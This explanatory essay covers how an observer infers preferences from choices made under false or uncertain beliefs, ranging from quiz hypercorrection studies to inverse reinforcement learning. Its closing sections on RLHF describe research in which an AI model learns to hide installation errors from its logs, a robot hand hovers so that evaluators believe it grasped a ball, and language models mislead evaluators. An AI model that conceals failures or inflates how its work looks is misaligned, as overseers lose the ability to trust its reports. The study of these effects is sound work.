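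The researchers also recorded the P300, an electrical response in the brain that grows with surprise. It was larger for both kinds of surprising shot. A larger P300 predicted more learning when the cannon could turn, but less learning when there were stray balls. An observer who measured the P300 would therefore still need to know what the participant thought the surprise meant.

According to Modirshanechi and colleagues, earlier experiments with similar tasks found that participants don't actively consider a possible change when they predict the next outcome, but do consider it once they have seen the outcome. A traveller who reasons this way wouldn't plan for a closure before setting out, but she might still revise her belief quickly when she reached the bridge. Her failure to hedge is therefore poor evidence that she will be stubborn.

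### Beliefs that leave no room for error

Bayes' rule can't correct a traveller who is completely certain that the bridge never closes, just as it couldn't correct Piet about his coin. She gave a closure a probability of zero, so when one happens, applying the rule would mean dividing zero by zero. She has to add a possibility that her model left out, such as closures for repairs, and decide for herself how likely it is.

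A traveller who is completely certain of a random law can, like Karl, put any number of closures down to bad luck, so they never contradict her belief.

Allowing for the possibility of change avoids both problems. As long as $p_c$ is above zero, an event that was impossible under the traveller's current belief pushes $\gamma$ to 1, and she starts again. If $p_c$ is exactly zero, she never does. Faraji and colleagues argue that people know their models of the world are simplistic and should be ready to adapt them. If so, people hold few beliefs with a probability of exactly one, however certain they say they are. The fixed internal model that Reddy and colleagues assume can't represent this readiness to adapt.

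### Confident mistakes in quizzes

Butterfield and Metcalfe found in earlier work that confident mistakes were easier to correct than less confident ones. Psychologists had expected the opposite, because people answering quiz questions are usually more confident in answers that come easily to mind, and such answers should interfere with learning new ones. *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) describes this earlier work and reports two further experiments.

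Students typed answers to general knowledge questions, such as which rock makes up most of Devils Tower (basalt). They rated their confidence on a scale from "sure incorrect" to "sure correct", then saw the right answer for a second and a half. A few minutes after the quiz, researchers gave them a surprise retest on the questions they had got wrong. On this retest, students were more likely to get a question right if they had been confident in their original mistake. Researchers call this the hypercorrection effect.

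Metcalfe, Butterfield and colleagues, in *Neural Correlates of People's Hypercorrection of Their False Beliefs*, found it again with people who saw the right answers while lying in a brain scanner. These are the percentages of mistakes that people corrected in the four studies:

| Confidence in the mistake | Earlier study (2001) | First 2006 experiment | Second 2006 experiment | Scanner study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
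| Low | 61% | 73% | 67% | 70% |
| Medium | 81% | 76% | 71% | 78% |
| High | 87% | 82% | 77% | 79% |

The effect is reliable but fairly small. The researchers measured it with a statistic called gamma, which was 0.13 and 0.16 in the two 2006 experiments and 0.14 in the scanner study. Suppose a person made two mistakes, was more confident in one than the other, and later corrected only one. A gamma of 0.14 means that about 57 percent of the time, she had been more confident in the mistake she corrected, compared with 50 percent by chance.

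This makes correction weak evidence that a mistake was confident. If an observer thinks a mistake was equally likely to have been confident or a guess, seeing the person correct it would raise the probability that it was confident to only 53 percent, based on the rates in the second 2006 experiment.

Other researchers have found the effect many times. Metcalfe and Eich, in *Memory and truth*, list studies that found it in children, young adults and, more weakly, older adults. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* found it among college students learning horticulture. Dolan (2021), in the news article *Psychologists have found that triggering large prediction errors helps*, describes a study with a similar result, in which people revised false beliefs more when those beliefs were further from the truth.

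Hypercorrection is consistent with the two-tallies example. A traveller who trusts a tally of 100 days has good reason to change her forecast only slightly after one closure. But a quiz question has one right answer, and the students had just seen it. Anyone who believed the feedback should have dropped her wrong answer at once, however confident she had been. So the later test mostly measured whether she remembered the new answer.

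### Attention or prior knowledge?

Butterfield and Metcalfe think that surprise helps people remember. To test this, they played faint tones while students read the right answers and asked them to press a key whenever they heard one. Students missed more tones after confident mistakes than after unconfident ones. They also missed more after correct guesses, which would have surprised them too. They were more likely to correct a mistake if they had missed the tone, presumably because they were concentrating on the answer.

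The scanner study supports part of this account. Areas in and around the anterior cingulate, at the front of the brain, were more active both after confident mistakes and after correct guesses. Two other areas responded specifically to confident mistakes. Metcalfe and colleagues suggest that people were holding the old and new answers in mind together and perhaps suppressing the old one. But no area was more active for mistakes that people later corrected than for those they didn't. The researchers had data from only 14 people, so they may have missed a real difference.

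The rival explanation is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know something about. Someone who is sure that Toronto is the capital of Canada has probably heard of Ottawa, so to learn the correction she only has to connect two things she already knows; someone who is only guessing may never have come across the right answer.

There is also good evidence for this. In the 2001 data, people made more confident mistakes on easier questions and corrected those mistakes more often. When Butterfield and Metcalfe controlled for how easy the questions were, the correlation between confidence and correction was only 0.11, though statistically significant. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) found that delaying the feedback did not weaken the effect, which counts slightly against the attention account if people's sense of their own confidence fades during the delay. Students'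 ratings of how far they had known the right answer all along have predicted correction much better than their confidence did.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but prior knowledge seems to matter more. If so, an observer who sees someone correct herself quickly may learn more about what else she knew than about how sure she had been.

### From facts to actions

People may not hypercorrect their beliefs about how their actions work. Metcalfe and colleagues cite research showing that people who learn only that they were wrong, and not what the right answer is, are unlikely to answer correctly later. A driver who misjudges her brakes isn't shown the right answer, and a player who crashes in Lunar Lander learns that something went wrong but not how strong the engine is or how fast the game runs.

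She must also apply what she learns to new situations, since no two landings are the same. In *Confident and Wrong*, Nebel describes a study of university students by Corral and Carpenter. The students showed the usual effect when they retook the same test, but not on an end-of-course test that included different questions. The researchers then asked changed questions straight after the feedback, and the results were nearly identical, which suggests that the change of questions mattered more than the delay.

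The cannon experiment is closer to everyday action, because participants had to move a shield in response to what they saw. But they already understood how to move the shield and were learning where the cannon was pointing. Their behaviour shows that people can use surprise sensibly when they know what kinds of change to expect, but not that a confident mistake about the controls is easier to correct than a tentative one. To test that, researchers would have to ask people how sure they were about what each control did, make the control do something else, and compare how quickly they adapted. Until someone does, an observer shouldn't assume that the quiz results apply to driving or flying.

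### What an observer can measure

Faraji and colleagues mention widened pupils, tense muscles and startled movements as visible signs of surprise. These signs can come before any change of belief. In an experiment on touch, *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning* found a brain signal that matched the commitment-based kind of surprise from about 70 milliseconds after each stimulus, and another that matched the change in belief between 140 and 180 milliseconds. An observer who sees a traveller flinch at the barrier has seen the initial surprise but doesn't yet know whether the traveller's beliefs have changed.

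A pause is harder to interpret. The traveller may be surprised, or she may have expected a possible closure and be checking the time before deciding what to do. Turning back is weak evidence of confident error on its own, since an unsure traveller would do the same. The student who walked past the first food truck was unsure, and he also turned back.

Rechecking is more useful if the observer offers the same information before and after the failure. Suppose each traveller values her time at $0.50 a minute and can pay $1 to learn whether the bridge is open that day. The traveller with the Beta(3,2) belief pays both times, because the answer is worth $4 to her when her forecast is 60 percent and $5 when it falls to 50 percent. The traveller who was 98 percent sure but allowed for a change wouldn't pay before the closure, when the answer was worth $0.20, but would pay afterwards, when it was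 worth $3.50. The traveller who moved from 99 to 98 percent wouldn't pay either time. Starting to check after a failure is therefore a better sign of corrected overconfidence than surprise is, if the price and the traveller's trust in the source stay the same.

A confident person who distrusts a correction can look stubborn. Suppose a passer-by who is right 90 percent of the time tells both travellers that the bridge is closed. The one who said 60 percent now puts the chance that it is open at 14 percent and turns round. The one who said 99 percent still puts it at 92 percent and drives on. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same report.

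Metcalfe and Eich's experiments show why it matters whether people accept a correction or only remember it. In the first, students had to learn an answer shown in red after each question, without being told whether it was true. The red answer was correct when the student had been wrong and incorrect when the student had been right. Students remembered the red answers better after confident mistakes than after unconfident ones (gamma = 0.29). But when they were later asked for the true answers, their confidence no longer reliably predicted which mistakes they corrected (gamma = 0.08). Students who had been confidently right tended to go back to their original answers.

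Willingness to accept correction isn't always a good sign, either. In another of the experiments, some students who had made a mistake then saw a second wrong answer as the correction. *Memory and truth* reports that people were more likely to remember the feedback after a confident mistake, whether the feedback was false (gamma of 0.40) or true (0.26).

Verbal reports help to separate these cases, especially if the observer asks before the outcome, because afterwards a traveller may say that she had suspected a closure all along. It also helps to ask how sure she is of her new belief. In a task where people predicted which word would follow a picture, *Inverse Hypercorrection of Metacognitive Errors* found that they adjusted their confidence more after being underconfident than after being overconfident. Someone might therefore correct a false belief and still be too sure of her next belief.

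### False models that survive failure

High confidence can explain why someone learns slowly, but not why she never learns. Even the traveller who has seen 99 open days would eventually switch routes. If someone keeps a false model after repeated failures, the observer needs a further explanation.

A person may learn from a correction and later return to the old belief. When Butterfield and Metcalfe asked people to write down three possible answers, high-confidence mistakes were more likely than others to reappear, even though people usually knew which answer was right. A later study tested some people after a week and reported its result in the title, *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011). Gordon, Quadflieg and colleagues note in *Keeping Track of 'Alternative Facts'* that misinformation, including in news reports, often goes on influencing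 people's reasoning after a correction. Some researchers think people never properly absorb the correction, while others think the old and new information compete.

Such persistence isn't inevitable. A meta-analysis of 75 studies concluded that attempts to correct false beliefs about science were, on average, unsuccessful, but Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that the corrections do work.

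A false belief can also last because each failure is weak evidence against it. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, gives the example of nurses who think more babies arrive at full moon, although they work on maternity wards and see the evidence every month. In Compte's model, people roughly tally the evidence for and against a theory and ignore anything that seems too weak to count. Ignoring weak evidence is sensible for most questions because it filters out noise, but it misleads people when a theory has rare, striking evidence in its favor and frequent but unremarkable evidence against it.

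Suppose a nurse wonders whether a full moon doubles the chance of a busy night from 10 to 20 percent. A busy night at full moon favours the theory by two to one, while a quiet one favours "no effect" by only nine to eight, so she ignores the quiet nights. If the moon has no effect, she can expect about 5 busy nights and 45 quiet ones in 50 full moons. If she counts only the busy nights, the evidence will seem to favour the theory by 32 to 1, even though all 50 nights together favour "no effect" by about 6 to 1.

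She could keep this belief for years without being certain of it or refusing to look at the evidence. Compte argues that people are less prone to this mistake when they consider evidence in large batches, so the observer could test for it by showing the nurse the ward's records for all 50 nights at once. If she changes her mind, she had probably been discounting the quiet nights one by one. If she doesn't, she may distrust the records or have some other reason to keep believing in the moon's effect.

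## How each assumption changes the preferences inferred

The traveller and the doctor show how far an observer's assumption about beliefs can change the preferences he infers.

### The traveller who didn't phone

Suppose a traveller takes the bridge route without phoning. A belief-state planner who favours the bridge turns down the call only if $20w(1-p)$ is no more than 5 dollars, which gives the observer an upper limit on how much she values a minute:

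$$w \le \frac{0.25}{1-p}$$

If the observer assumes that the traveller gave "open" a probability of 0.6, he infers that a minute is worth at most $0.625 to her. If he assumes 0.95, the limit rises to $5 a minute, or $300 an hour. If he assumes that she was certain, he can't infer any limit, because she would then have refused to pay for the call however much she valued her time.

Nora and Max both take the bridge without phoning. The bridge is closed, but Nora thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is open, and Max is certain that it is.

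| | Observer assumes "60% open" | Observer assumes certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nora is unsure and values a minute at $0.50 | At most $0.625 a minute, which is correct | No limit, which is true but unhelpful |
| Max is certain and values a minute at $2 | At most $0.625 a minute, which is less than a third of the true value | No limit, which is all that his choice can show |

Wrongly treating Max as unsure is the worse mistake here, because it leads the observer to a false conclusion, while wrongly treating Nora as certain only makes him miss something he could have learned. An assistant that relied on the false conclusion would turn down a $10 taxi that saved Max ten minutes, even though those minutes are worth $20 to him.

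When a traveller does phone, the assumption of certainty misleads the observer. Suppose Nora is in more of a hurry one day, values a minute at $2, and makes the call. An observer who assumes "60% open" correctly infers that a minute is worth at least $0.625 to her. An observer who assumes she was certain has to explain the call as noise or a liking for phone calls.

An observer who doesn't know how sure she was can learn only that $w(1-p)$ is at least 0.25, provided the bridge was her best guess. She might value a minute at $0.50 and think the bridge was as likely to be closed as open, or value a minute at $25 and be 99 percent sure the bridge was open.

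An observer can also consider several possible beliefs. Suppose he thinks a minute is equally likely to be worth $0.50 or $2 to a traveller, and that she is equally likely to have given "open" a probability of 0.6 or 0.95. Of the four combinations, only a traveller who values a minute at $2 and gave "open" a probability of 0.6 would phone. If she doesn't phone, three combinations remain, and the probability that a minute is worth $2 to her falls from one half to one third. An observer who had assumed 0.6 would have ruled out $2, and one who had assumed 0.95 would have learned nothing about the value of a minute.

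If the traveller may have been 95 percent sure, even the assistant's most cautious choice about the $20 toll road could lose her almost $20. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for that decision.

### When the observer assumes she knew the facts

An observer who assumes the demonstrator was certain may also assume they were right. Max drives to a closed bridge, and his trip takes 60 minutes when it could have taken 40. If he knew the bridge was closed, he must have enjoyed the drive enough to make up for the extra 20 minutes, which are worth $40 to him.

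In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans gave a similar example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk, when she wanted a drink. If he then tries to help by suggesting a scenic route past several other closed cafés, he will make things worse.

Their second example is a person who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. He may falsely believe that it works, he may have picked up the wrong pill, or he may want its side effects. Each explanation calls for a different kind of help. If he believes the drug works, he wants to get well and would benefit from another drug, but if he wants the side effects, he would object to the change.

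An observer can also go wrong by underestimating what people know. A driver who leaves the motorway for a slow back road may seem to like back roads, when she really left because she heard on the radio about an accident ahead. So the observer has to consider what each of them knew that the other didn't.

A wrong assumption may not lead to poor predictions. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she simply enjoys the task will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. An observer who understands her goal but makes a few small errors about how she pursues it could easily do worse.

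More data can even strengthen a wrong conclusion. Steinhardt and Evans simulated inferences about Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last one. After six days, a model that treated her as rational apart from some noise gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. A model that allowed for procrastination never gave this a high probability. Alice delays because of temptation rather than a false belief, but an observer who is wrong about someone's beliefs can also become more confident in a wrong conclusion as data accumulates.

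### The doctor who misreads the evidence

False beliefs about risk distort inferences more gradually. The figures below are calculated from the threshold rule that Laidlaw and Russell analyse, not measured from real doctors.

A doctor treats patients when he thinks their chance of a heart attack is at least 20 percent. The threshold rule implies that he considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment. The observer can't see what the doctor thinks, so he uses the patients' records to work out the risk that the evidence warrants, and looks for the level at which the doctor starts to treat.

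The doctor's errors are easiest to describe in odds, where a 20 percent chance is 1 to 4. Suppose he is overconfident and his log-odds are twice what the evidence warrants. Doubling the log-odds squares the odds, so when the evidence warrants odds of 1 to 2, he believes 1 to 4. He therefore starts treating at a true risk of 33 percent. An observer who assumes that his beliefs are calibrated (match the true risks) infers that he considers a missed heart attack only twice as bad as a needless treatment.

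Now suppose he overestimates every risk, so that his odds are three times too high. He believes the odds are 1 to 4 when the evidence warrants 1 to 12, so he starts treating at a true risk of about 8 percent. The same observer would infer a weight of 12.

In general, if the evidence warrants odds of $o$, the doctor believes $k\,o^{\lambda}$, and his true weight is $W$, then the observer infers

$$\hat{W} = (kW)^{1/\lambda}$$

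| How the doctor reads the evidence | True risk at which he starts treating | Weight the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 20% | 4 |
| His log-odds are twice what they should be | 33% | 2 |
| His log-odds are half what they should be | 6% | 16 |
| His odds are three times too high | 8% | 12 |
| His odds are three times too low | 43% | 1.3 |

All five doctors have the same preferences. An overconfident doctor with a weight of 4 treats exactly the same patients as a calibrated doctor with a weight of 2, so watching more treatment decisions won't help the observer tell them apart and will only make him more confident in the wrong weight.

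If an observer assumes that the doctor is as unsure as the evidence warrants, the inferred weight approaches 1 as the doctor's overconfidence grows, whatever his true weight is. In the extreme case, he is certain that every patient with more than a 50 percent chance of a heart attack is having one and that nobody else is. His decisions then reveal nothing about how he weighs the two mistakes, just as if he had a perfect test, but the observer would conclude that he minds both equally.

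A wrong weight doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions right away. If a hospital builds a tool that uses the true risks and the inferred weight of 2, the tool will treat patients whose true risk is at least 33 percent. It will make the same decisions as the overconfident doctor, including his errors. For example, it will send home a patient with a true risk of 25 percent, even though the doctor would want her treated if he knew that risk. By his own standards, leaving her untreated does as much expected harm as $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ needless treatment, while treating her does only 0.75 as much.

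So the error matters most to an observer who wants to improve on the doctor or judge him. Laidlaw and Russell suggest that inferred weights could show whether doctors follow guidelines on how to balance the two kinds of mistake. If the guideline set the weight at 4, all but one of the doctors in the table would appear to violate it, although they all agree with it.

Diagnostic tests could separate the doctor's beliefs from his preferences, much as phone calls can for travellers. A perfect test is worth most to him at his threshold, where he would accept one up to $W/(1+W)$ times as burdensome as a needless treatment. That limit is 80 percent for a weight of 4 and 67 percent for a calibrated doctor with a weight of 2. It depends on what the doctor believes about the patient, not on her true risk, so with a weight of 4 it stays at 80 percent however he misreads the records. The observer would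 have to watch him choose among tests with different burdens, and the doctor would have to trust the tests.

### How much damage a small error can do

Observers rarely know a demonstrator's beliefs exactly, and Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that small errors about those beliefs may not lead to small errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had presumed that they would, at least for beliefs about the dynamics.

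Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank every possible policy. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are opposite, and for almost any two rewards picked at random it is close to 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who is even slightly wrong about the dynamics can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. The result holds for demonstrators who always choose the best action, those who follow the softmax rule, and those described by almost any other sensible model.

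For example, suppose the traveller values a minute at $1 and believes the bridge is open with probability 0.6. The bridge route is worth $-10$ to her if the bridge is open and $-60$ if it is closed, for an average of $-30$. Only this average affects her choice. Rewards of $-610$ for an open bridge and $+840$ for a closed one also average $-30$, so they fit her behaviour just as well.

If the probability is really 0.61, an error of one percentage point is enough to make the two sets of rewards lead to different decisions. The bridge is worth $-29.5$ on average under the true rewards and $-44.5$ under the strange ones. The long route is worth $-40$, so an assistant with the true rewards would take the bridge and an assistant with the strange ones would take the long route.

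Such preferences about bridges are implausible, and an observer who assumes that the traveller's reward depends only on how long she travels has already ruled them out. Skalse and Abate accept that their result describes the worst case and that restricting the possible rewards might avoid it. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward, which is hard to ensure when the observer doesn't know what it is.

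The restriction works well for the traveller who didn't phone, as long as she wasn't too certain. Changing the assumed probability from 0.60 to 0.61 raises the limit on the value of a minute only from $0.625 to $0.64, but changing it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the limit, from $12.50 to $25. So even with sensible restrictions, a small error about a demonstrator's beliefs can greatly change the preferences inferred when the demonstrator is nearly certain.

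Skalse and Abate also give an example in which the error is larger. A demonstrator on a grid thinks the floor is slippery. When she tries to step right, she expects to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. In fact the floor isn't slippery, so she would always move straight right.

One reward that fits her behaviour might give 3 for a move straight to the right and nothing for the diagonals. Another might give $-3$ for that move and 3 for each of the right-hand diagonals. (Moves to the left get the opposite values.) She expects trying to step right to be worth 1 on average under either reward, so she would behave the same way under both. On the real floor there are no diagonal moves, and an assistant following one reward would go in the opposite direction from an assistant following the other. Even an observer who knows exactly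 what she believes could infer the wrong reward, because both fit her choices equally well.

Errors about noise are much less serious. Skalse and Abate note that an observer can be wrong about $\sigma$ in the softmax rule by any amount and still rank policies correctly, because changing $\sigma$ only rescales the rewards. (The scale itself would be wrong, which matters if the observer wants to know what a minute is worth in dollars.)

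*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a different kind of mistake, in which the demonstrator is slightly wrong about the task's objective. The reward learned from her carries over to new dynamics about as well as she would herself, apart from the usual error from limited data. A trainee who slightly misunderstands what her employer wants is therefore a safer source of rewards than these worst cases might suggest, provided the observer knows how she thinks the world works.

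### Rating what you can only partly see

Many AI systems learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of a system's behaviour, an algorithm infers a reward from their comparisons, and developers train the system to maximise that reward. In RLHF, the person making the comparisons is the demonstrator and the algorithm is the observer.

The evaluator may not have seen everything the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only some observations $o$, such as a log file, and has to judge what happened. If $B(s|o)$ is the probability she gives to a sequence of events $s$, and $G(s)$ is how much that sequence is worth to her, then she values what she sees at

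$$\sum_s B(s|o)\,G(s)$$

She compares two logs by applying the softmax rule to these values. Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it treats her rating as a rating of what the system actually did. The system therefore learns to do what looks good to her.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. With one of the penalties for hiding errors that Lang and colleagues used, the possible results are worth this much to the evaluator:

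| What the assistant did | Worth to the evaluator | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Installed both | 11 | Both successes |
| Installed the drivers and stopped | 1 | The drivers only |
| Failed to install CUDA and let the error appear | $-4$ | The drivers and an error |
| Failed to install CUDA and hid the error | $-5$ | The drivers only |

If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she values the log at $-2$. That is better than the $-4$ for a visible error, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. Hiding errors then seems to be worth 4.5 on average, compared with 3.5 for leaving them visible, but hiding them is really worth 3.

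Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system causes the evaluator to overestimate it more, and so gets a better rating. In this example, hiding errors stops being worthwhile once the evaluator is more than five sixths sure that a quiet log means a hidden failure.

But suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 percent of the time, so the assistant should install the drivers and stop. An evaluator who is 90 percent sure that a quiet log hides a failure values that choice at $-4.4$. The assistant therefore learns to attempt the installation with all its errors showing, which is worth $-2.5$ on average, even though stopping is worth 1. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the system gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard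 she has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues prove that a system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when three conditions hold. Each state always produces the same observation, the system has learned a policy that gets the best ratings but is not best for the evaluator, and the policy that is best for her would not have got the best ratings.

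The evaluator's beliefs can change what the system learns even when her preferences stay the same. In another example, an assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for calculations. A successful installation of NumPy normally leaves nothing in the log, and the evaluator wants it installed this way. If she readily assumes that NumPy was installed when the log shows nothing about it, the assistant learns to stop after Python and still be credited with installing both. If she seldom assumes this, it learns to produce a long log that she doesn't want to read.

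### What a low rating means

Suppose an evaluator gives the log that shows only the drivers a rating of $-2$. What the observer should conclude depends on what she thought had happened:

| What the evaluator believes about the log | What her rating of $-2$ implies |
|---|---|
| The assistant certainly stopped after the drivers | Stopping there is worth $-2$ to her |
| The assistant may have stopped or hidden a failure, with equal probability | Stopping and hiding a failure average $-2$, so if stopping is worth 1, hiding a failure is worth $-5$ |
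| The assistant certainly hid a failure | Hiding a failure is worth $-2$ to her |

Suppose the assistant did hide a failure. The evaluator who is sure that it stopped has a confident false belief. She gives a low rating because she thinks the work is unfinished, so her rating contains no information about how she feels about hidden errors. The evaluator who is unsure whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure knows that the log may be incomplete, and her rating partly reflects her dislike of being deceived. An observer who interpreted both ratings the same way would misunderstand at least one of them.

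Knowing that the evaluator is suspicious isn't enough to infer how much she minds a hidden failure, either. Suppose stopping is worth 1 and a visible failure $-4$. She would give a rating of $-2$ if she were 60 percent sure of a hidden failure and minded it as much as a visible one. She would give the same rating if she were 30 percent sure and minded it five points more than a visible one. As with the traveller who phones, the observer sees only the combined effect of her belief and her preference.

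Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that is given the evaluator's beliefs and accounts for them. This version learned the best policy in three of four simulated settings, while ordinary RLHF learned it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that setting didn't fully determine what the evaluator wanted.

This remaining ambiguity can be dangerous. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The evaluator's ratings therefore determine only the average value she places on the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with errors suppressed still fits her ratings if it assigns a low enough value to success without suppression. An assistant trained on that reward function would suppress errors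 even though the algorithm modelled her beliefs perfectly.

Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings leave no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small errors in what the algorithm infers. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, whose examples depend on many rewards fitting the same behaviour. Together, the results suggest that the observer should worry less about getting the beliefs exactly right than about whether the data would determine the preferences if the beliefs were right. The guarantee weakens as the ratings come closer to being ambiguous.

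### Modelling what evaluators believe

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator can't realistically be expected to assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe her beliefs by listing the features that matter to her and how strongly she thinks each one is present. They recall a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rated it highly. If the algorithm had information about what the evaluators believed, it could attribute their high ratings to grasping rather than hovering.

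Lang and Forré also consider an evaluator who rates blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one. Suppose working code is worth 2 to her and a security flaw $-5$. She rates the flawed block at 2 because she believes it has no flaw. An observer who assumes she saw the flaw will conclude that she doesn't mind security flaws. An observer who knows she missed it won't conclude this, but he still can't tell how she feels about flaws, because even a reward that favours them would fit all her ratings.

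Lang and Forré solve this by adding a block with a flaw that she does notice. If she rates it at $-3$, the observer can work out that a flaw is worth $-5$ to her. She is still wrong about the other block, but this no longer matters as long as the observer knows which flaw she noticed and which she missed.

Since observers seldom know this much, Lang and Forré relax the requirement. The observer can use a broader model of her beliefs, as long as it can reproduce every combination of ratings and true values that the correct model allows. If her ratings leave no ambiguity under the broader model, the observer will infer the right values without having to identify the correct model. But a broader model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct one, and sometimes more. Lang and Forré propose building such models from the internal features of large AI systems, but they don't test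 the idea.

Evidence suggests that evaluators' beliefs affect real ratings. Lang and Forré cite research in which language models misled people who lacked the time or skill to check their answers, so those people overestimated how well the models had done. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) examines evaluators' beliefs about how capable a system is. An evaluator who thinks a robot is an expert climber might prefer that it take a steep short cut, while one who thinks it is clumsy might prefer the footpath, even if both only want it to arrive safely and soon. In the paper's human study, beliefs about capability significantly affected people's preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. Simulations also showed that evaluators often do worse by assuming the system will act optimally. This suggests that developers could sometimes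 correct evaluators' beliefs before asking for ratings, which is probably easier than allowing for false beliefs afterwards.

The problem grows as AI systems take on longer tasks. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on Lang and colleagues' work and considers evaluators who lack the time or capacity to check everything an AI agent has done. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that a reward model based only on the latest observation can't distinguish between the different histories that led to it. Their method interprets people's comparisons through the learner's own estimated beliefs, which suits an evaluator who is unsure and weighs the evidence well. If she is confident but wrong about what happened, the method will attribute her rating to events she never thought had occurred.
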